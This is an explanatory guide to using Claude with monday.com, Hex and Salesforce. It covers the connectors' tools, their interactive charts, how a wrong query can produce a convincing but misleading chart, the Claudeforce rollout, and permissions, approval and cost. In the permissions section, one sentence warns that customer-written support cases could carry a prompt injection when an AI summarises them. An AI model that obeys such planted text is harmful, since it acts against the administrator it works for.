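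Every monday.com account includes the server that Claude connects to, but an administrator can restrict access. Claude's tool calls count toward the account's daily limit on API requests, according to *Platform MCP overview*, so heavy use could affect other software that shares the limit. Scalekit counted 106 tools on the server in late November 2026 and classed 13 as destructive. Someone who only wants to follow and update projects can block those 13 in Claude's settings.

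### Does monday.com's interface still work in Claude?

The monday.com connector probably doesn't display an interactive interface, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's help page leaves monday.com out of its examples of interactive connectors. Anthropic's directory page for the connector, *monday.com*, listed 24 tools at the end of November 2026, none of which displays an interface. monday.com's own guide, *Connect monday MCP with Claude*, doesn't mention an interface either.

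The directory page is weak evidence because it lists less than a quarter of the tools Scalekit found. The guide looks old because its screenshots date from August 2025 and it still describes the connector as limited to paid Claude plans.

The best evidence that the interface still exists is Scalekit's list, which includes all four of monday.com's display tools:

| Tool | What appears in the chat | Where the content comes from |
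|---|---|---|
| `show-table` | A board as a table, with filters if requested | monday.com, using the board's ID |
| `show-battery` | A bar showing how many items have each status | Numbers supplied by the AI model |
| `show-chart` | A pie or bar chart | Numbers supplied by the AI model |
| `show-assign` | Tasks beside suggested people | The AI model's suggestions |

So monday.com's server still includes the interface, but Claude may not display it. *monday MCP available tools* says that some of these components work only in certain AI products. Hex's documentation, by contrast, specifically describes Hex charts appearing in Claude.

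A setting may also keep some people from seeing the interface. monday.com released the display tools as an experiment, and users had to add `beta=true` to the server's address to turn them on. *Enabling monday UI Components in ChatGPT* gives this instruction only for ChatGPT, but Lavi explains that anyone who didn't opt in got the version without the interface.

The quickest test is to ask Claude to "show my board as an interactive table". If Claude replies in text, the user can look for `show-table` among monday.com's tools in Claude's connector settings. If it's missing, adding monday.com as a custom connector with `beta=true` in the address might restore it. Reading and updating boards by text should work either way.

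### When an adjustable chart beats text

Text is enough when the answer is one number, such as how many people created an account last week. A chart is more useful for showing a pattern, such as whether sign-ups fell suddenly or declined gradually over two months. Lavi argues that developers should add an interface only where seeing something is better than reading about it, citing the battery as a good example and a complicated settings panel as a bad one.

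Amplitude promised at launch that people could change a chart's settings themselves, whereas Lavi thinks the AI model should choose the data, so that a user types "Show me items assigned to me that are overdue" instead of setting two filters. In Lavi's view, clicks suit predictable next steps, such as opening the stuck items, and prompts suit everything else.

Lavi is right that requests with several conditions are quicker to type than to set up in menus. But date ranges and user groups are predictable too, and a control is a more reliable way to change them than a prompt. When the museum's web manager uses a control to change the chart from 30 days to 90, everything else should stay the same. If the manager types a new request, Claude might choose a different event or drop a filter, and the two charts would no longer be comparable. Controls also make it easy to try five date ranges in a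 few seconds, which few people would do if each one took another prompt, let alone another Thread in Hex.

Lavi also called putting a full application inside a chat "a trap", because it would load slowly and split the user's attention. Claude's newer side panel reduces the problem, but a small chart is still better for a quick question.

### How a wrong query makes a convincing chart

A chart can look fine without answering the user's question. Suppose Claude picks the event "Opened sign-up form" instead of "Created account" and titles the chart "Weekly sign-ups". Over a month, the number of people opening the form rises from 400 to 600 a week, while the number of new accounts falls from 120 to 90. The chart shows sign-ups growing by half when they have fallen by a quarter.

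Changing the date range or user group won't fix this, since the chart will still show the wrong event. The manager may trust the chart more after exploring it, because every version is consistent with the others.

The shop manager's question shows how several different charts can all seem right. These are invented figures for two products:

| July to September | Guidebook | Dinosaur lamp |
|---|---|---|
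| Price | $15 | $40 |
| Units ordered | 620 | 900 |
| Units refunded | 20 | 500 |
| Units kept | 600 | 400 |
| Income after refunds | $9,000 | $16,000 |

The query above excludes refunded orders, so the guidebook comes first with 600 units. Without the line that excludes them, the lamp comes first with 900. The lamp also comes first if "best-selling" means highest income. All three results could appear under the title "Best-selling products, last quarter", and a manager who saw only the 900 figure might order more of a lamp that most customers return.

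Hex has the clearest advantage here because the user can open the query and see how it treats refunds. The museum can also define "best-selling" once in a semantic model, so the agent doesn't have to guess what it means. But reading the SQL won't reveal problems in the data, such as unrecorded refunds.

One sample question in Hex's launch post is how a company's web pages compare with "industry benchmarks", which the company's own database may not contain. The user should ask where any benchmark came from before putting it on a slide.

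monday.com's charts need particular care. `show-table` gets its rows from the board, but `show-chart` draws whatever labels and numbers the AI model gives it. If Claude reads only the first page of a long board and counts the bugs itself, the chart will be wrong and nothing in it will show that items are missing. It's safer to ask Claude to use `board_insights`, which has monday.com do the counting, and then compare the total with the number of items on the board.

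A similar problem can arise when Claude runs a Hex notebook itself. Hex gives Claude only a limited number of rows to preview. It reports when it has cut a result short, but a total Claude adds up from those rows would still be too low. Hex also reuses saved query results by default and warns that an output may come from an earlier run, so a chart made after a correction could still show the old mistake.

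With any of the three apps, it helps to ask Claude to list under the chart what it counted, for which dates and with which filters. The user can also start with a period for which they already know the answer. If the museum's ticket system recorded 120 new accounts last week and the chart shows 400, the manager can catch the mistake before anyone makes a decision based on the chart.

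## Salesforce: the integration announced as coming soon

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. In January 2026 Anthropic listed the Salesforce integration as "coming soon" and promised that it would bring "enterprise context" to Claude through Agentforce 360, so that teams could "reason, collaborate, and act from a single, connected interface". A Salesforce product reached Claude in September. It does much of what the companies promised, but in a different way, and still seems to be in beta.

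### What Agentforce 360 was supposed to do in Claude

Agentforce 360 is Salesforce's platform for AI agents, programs that can answer questions and carry out tasks such as updating a customer's record. Salesforce's *Welcome to the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) presented it in October 2025 as a way to connect people and AI agents in one system. A related product, Data 360, combines customer data that a company holds in different places, so an agent can see both what a customer has bought and what problems they have reported. "Enterprise context" is a marketing term for these records and the company's rules for using them.

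Anthropic's one line didn't explain how this would work, but Salesforce's own announcement said people would explore ideas in Claude and trigger Agentforce actions from there, while Salesforce ran and controlled the actions. The AI Economy's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026), a newsletter issue from launch day, described Claude passing a request to Agentforce, which would do the reasoning, act in Salesforce and send back an answer. Claude would have had roughly the role it has with Hex, whose own agent handles most of each request.

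Suppose Northgate Hosting, the server company from the Box example, uses Salesforce. One of its salespeople has a call tomorrow with the web agency, whose contract renews on 1 June 2027. In Salesforce, the agency is an account and the renewal is an opportunity, meaning a possible sale. Before the call, the salesperson asks Claude, "Give me a briefing on the agency's account." Afterwards, they type, "Log the call and mark the renewal as at risk."

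The scenario is invented, but Anthropic and Salesforce document similar requests for the products they have since released. Anthropic's *Salesforce*, the connector's directory page, suggests asking for an account briefing with recent activity, open opportunities and key contacts, or for a draft update on a renewal. Salesforce's *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)*, the documentation for the server behind that connector, includes the sample prompt "Log a call in Salesforce".

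### The partnership before the launch

Anthropic and Salesforce had been partners since 2024, according to The AI Economy, and they expanded the partnership in October 2025. Claude became a preferred model for Agentforce in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, and Salesforce began giving Claude Code to its engineers. RBC Wealth Management was already using Claude in Agentforce to prepare its advisers for client meetings.

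In the same announcement, Anthropic listed an Agentforce 360 integration for Claude as "under development" and promised more details in the coming months. The January announcement was therefore the second for the same plan, and it still gave no date. Salesforce-owned Slack already had a working MCP server by then, which probably explains why it was ready for launch day and Agentforce wasn't.

### From "coming soon" to a beta

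In spring 2026 Salesforce introduced Headless 360, a set of connections that let AI agents use its data and functions without its screens. In *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026), Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, explains that customers began connecting Claude to Headless 360, but each employee had to find an MCP server and work out how to set it up. When Salesforce raised the problem with Anthropic, it learned that Anthropic's staff already used Salesforce almost entirely through Claude. The two companies turned that internal setup into a product.

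Salesforce opened the beta of its Headless 360 MCP server in July. On 26 August, Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership called Claudeforce and a pilot of the partnership's first product, Salesforce in Claude, for selected customers. The product entered beta on 15 September, according to Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude*.

Customers can now reach Salesforce from Claude through the connector, which gives Claude access to Salesforce's server, or through Salesforce in Claude, a plugin for Cowork. The plugin adds 37 skills, which are written instructions for sales tasks such as preparing for a call or reviewing the pipeline (the deals a team hopes to close).

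Neither Salesforce nor Anthropic seems to have announced a full release by early December. In September, *Why Salesforce's Licensing Problem May Damage Claudeforce's Adoption Numbers* (Semjonova, 2026) reported that Salesforce's president, Miguel Milano, expected one at the company's Dreamforce conference that month. Anthropic's directory still labelled the connector "Beta" in late October.

Anthropic's January announcement still listed Salesforce under "Coming soon" in late November, more than two months after the plugin came out. Probably nobody updated the line, even though someone had revised the list of plans further down the page. Or Anthropic may still be waiting for the product it described in January, since no Agentforce app with an interface built by Salesforce appears to have been released in Claude.

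### How Claude prepares a briefing and logs a call

An administrator connects the plugin once for the whole sales team. When a salesperson first opens it, Claude reads that person's data in Salesforce, Slack and any other connected service, and builds a dashboard of their accounts and pipeline.

When Northgate's salesperson asks for the briefing, Claude looks for a skill that fits. Salesforce's *Claudeforce* (2026), the product page, names one called `call-prep`. Claude reads the skill's instructions and then gets the records from Salesforce's MCP server. The plugin probably uses the same server as the connector, which has only four tools:

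| Tool | What it does | In the Northgate example |
|---|---|---|
| `discover` | Searches for Salesforce operations that fit the request | Finds ways to read an account and log a call |
| `describe` | Returns the full specification of one operation | Shows what details a call record needs |
| `dispatch_readonly` | Runs an operation that only retrieves information | Gets the agency's contacts and recent activity |
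| `dispatch` | Runs an operation, including one that changes data | Logs the call and updates the renewal |

Salesforce has thousands of features. Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026) explains that if each had its own tool, an AI model would have to read thousands of descriptions before it could do anything. Asana cut its tool list for a similar reason and then had to add many tools back. Salesforce can avoid that by adding operations behind `discover` without changing its four tools. But with this design, Claude may need three calls to log one phone conversation, and it can still pick the wrong operation.

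At the start of the beta, the server offered only dozens of operations, most of them setup tasks for administrators. It could read, create and update records, which covers the Northgate example, but a less common request may fail because Salesforce hasn't added that operation yet.

In the Salesforce integration, Claude also generates the interactive views itself, whereas Asana and Slack built the previews that Claude displays in their launch apps. None of the four tools is described as displaying anything. A salesperson can therefore ask for a view that Salesforce never designed, such as every renewal before July with the date of the last call. Forrester's *Claudeforce The AI Interface Salesforce Never Built* welcomed the product for this reason, as the first chance for salespeople to get away from a CRM's fixed screens. But a view that Claude designs may leave out a field that Salesforce's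 own page always shows, so it's worth opening the original record before an important call.

### How much time does it save?

Stokes told Nuñez that deciding which deals to work on each morning takes "like 10,000 clicks" in Salesforce and about 30 seconds in Claude. TechInformed noted that the interview cited no independent benchmark. At one click a second, 10,000 clicks would take almost three hours, so the figure is surely an exaggeration, though Claude is probably faster at reading dozens of records.

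The companies also say their 37 skills are much more than generic CRM prompts. PPC Land's *Salesforce puts 37 prebuilt sales skills inside Claude for pilot customers* pointed out that Salesforce's release gave no evidence for this. The State of AI considered it a good sign that the product began in Anthropic's own sales team, which is fair, but Anthropic's staff know Claude unusually well. A sales team could test the skills by asking for briefings on five familiar accounts, once with the plugin and once with only the connector, and comparing what each version missed.

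### Permissions and approval

As with the launch apps, Claude has only the user's permissions. Salesforce applies these down to individual fields, such as a customer's credit limit, and its audit trail records everything Claude does under the user's name.

A company's business rules should also apply to requests made through Claude. If Northgate had set up Salesforce to require a manager's approval for discounts above 10%, a 15% discount requested through Claude should still need that approval.

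TechInformed advised companies to check that their existing permissions are appropriate before connecting an AI agent. Many employees can probably open records they have never looked at, and Claude makes those records much easier to find.

According to Anthropic, Claude updates Salesforce once the salesperson approves. The connector has no preview tool, so the approval probably happens in the chat or at Claude's ordinary approval prompt. Setting `dispatch` to "Always allow" would let Claude log a call without asking, but also delete a record or deactivate a colleague's account, if the user has permission to do those things and the server offers the operation. Salesforce recommends requiring approval for tools that change settings or data, especially for administrators. `dispatch_readonly` can't change anything, so someone who wants only briefings can allow that tool and block `dispatch`.

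Administrators also need to be careful when they ask Claude to summarise support cases, because customers write parts of them and could include a prompt injection.

Under the January plan, Agentforce would have done the reasoning inside Salesforce, and Claude might have received little more than the answer. Now Claude reads the records itself, so their contents go to Anthropic. Salesforce advertises zero data retention for Anthropic's Sonnet, Opus and Haiku models, meaning that Anthropic doesn't keep the data after answering. The list leaves out Fable, another Anthropic model, so a company that depends on this protection should ask whether it covers Fable before letting salespeople use that model with customer records.

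### Who can use it, and what it costs

Customers need one contract with Salesforce and another with Anthropic for Claude. Stokes acknowledged to Nuñez that customers couldn't yet buy the two together. Salesforce charges by use. Each edition of its software includes a certain number of API calls (requests from other programs), and higher editions include more. One briefing can take several calls, so the cost will be hard to estimate until a team has used the plugin for a few weeks.

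The need for a premium edition may be the larger obstacle. Semjonova quotes Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, telling investors that customers who want Claudeforce or Headless "need to move to our premium edition". His mention of Headless suggests that the restriction covers the connector as well as the plugin. According to Milano, only 5% of the people using Salesforce's sales and service products had upgraded to the higher editions. Salesforce had also just launched three new editions, Core, Advanced and Max, and it wasn't clear in September which would include Claudeforce.

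On Claude's side, Anthropic's announcement of the plugin is filed under Claude Enterprise, so smaller paid plans may not include it.

A company that already pays for ChatGPT may not need Claude for this. On 2 December 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced ChatGPTforce, a similar partnership with OpenAI. The ChatGPTforce plugin also uses Salesforce's new MCP server and has skills for marketing and revenue operations as well as sales.

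### Other products that combine Claude and Salesforce

Claudeforce is the name of the whole partnership, which also puts Claude inside Salesforce's own products. That makes it easy to buy or switch on the wrong thing:

| Product | Where the user types | What Claude does | How it reaches Salesforce data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce in Claude | Claude | Answers the user and updates records | Through Salesforce's MCP server |
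| Claude in Agentforce | Wherever the company has put its Salesforce agent | Supplies the reasoning for that agent | The agent already runs in Salesforce |
| Slackbot with outside MCP servers | Slack | Powers Slackbot by default | Through whichever servers the company connects |
| Claude Tag | Slack | Replies as a member of the channel | Through a connection an administrator sets up |

When Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, connects to an outside MCP server, it plays the role that Claude's application plays with the launch apps. A company could therefore use Claude's model to work with Asana or Salesforce from Slack without opening Claude.

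Anthropic's *Connect Salesforce* explains how to let Claude Tag read and update CRM records. Claude Tag's access may differ from the salesperson's, so @Claude may answer a question about an account differently from the plugin.

Claude in Agentforce suits companies that don't want customer records to leave Salesforce. According to Anthropic, all of Claude's traffic there stays within Salesforce's private cloud, which is why Anthropic and Salesforce offered it first to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. A Northgate salesperson could get much the same briefing from an Agentforce agent that uses Claude, but not in a Claude conversation.
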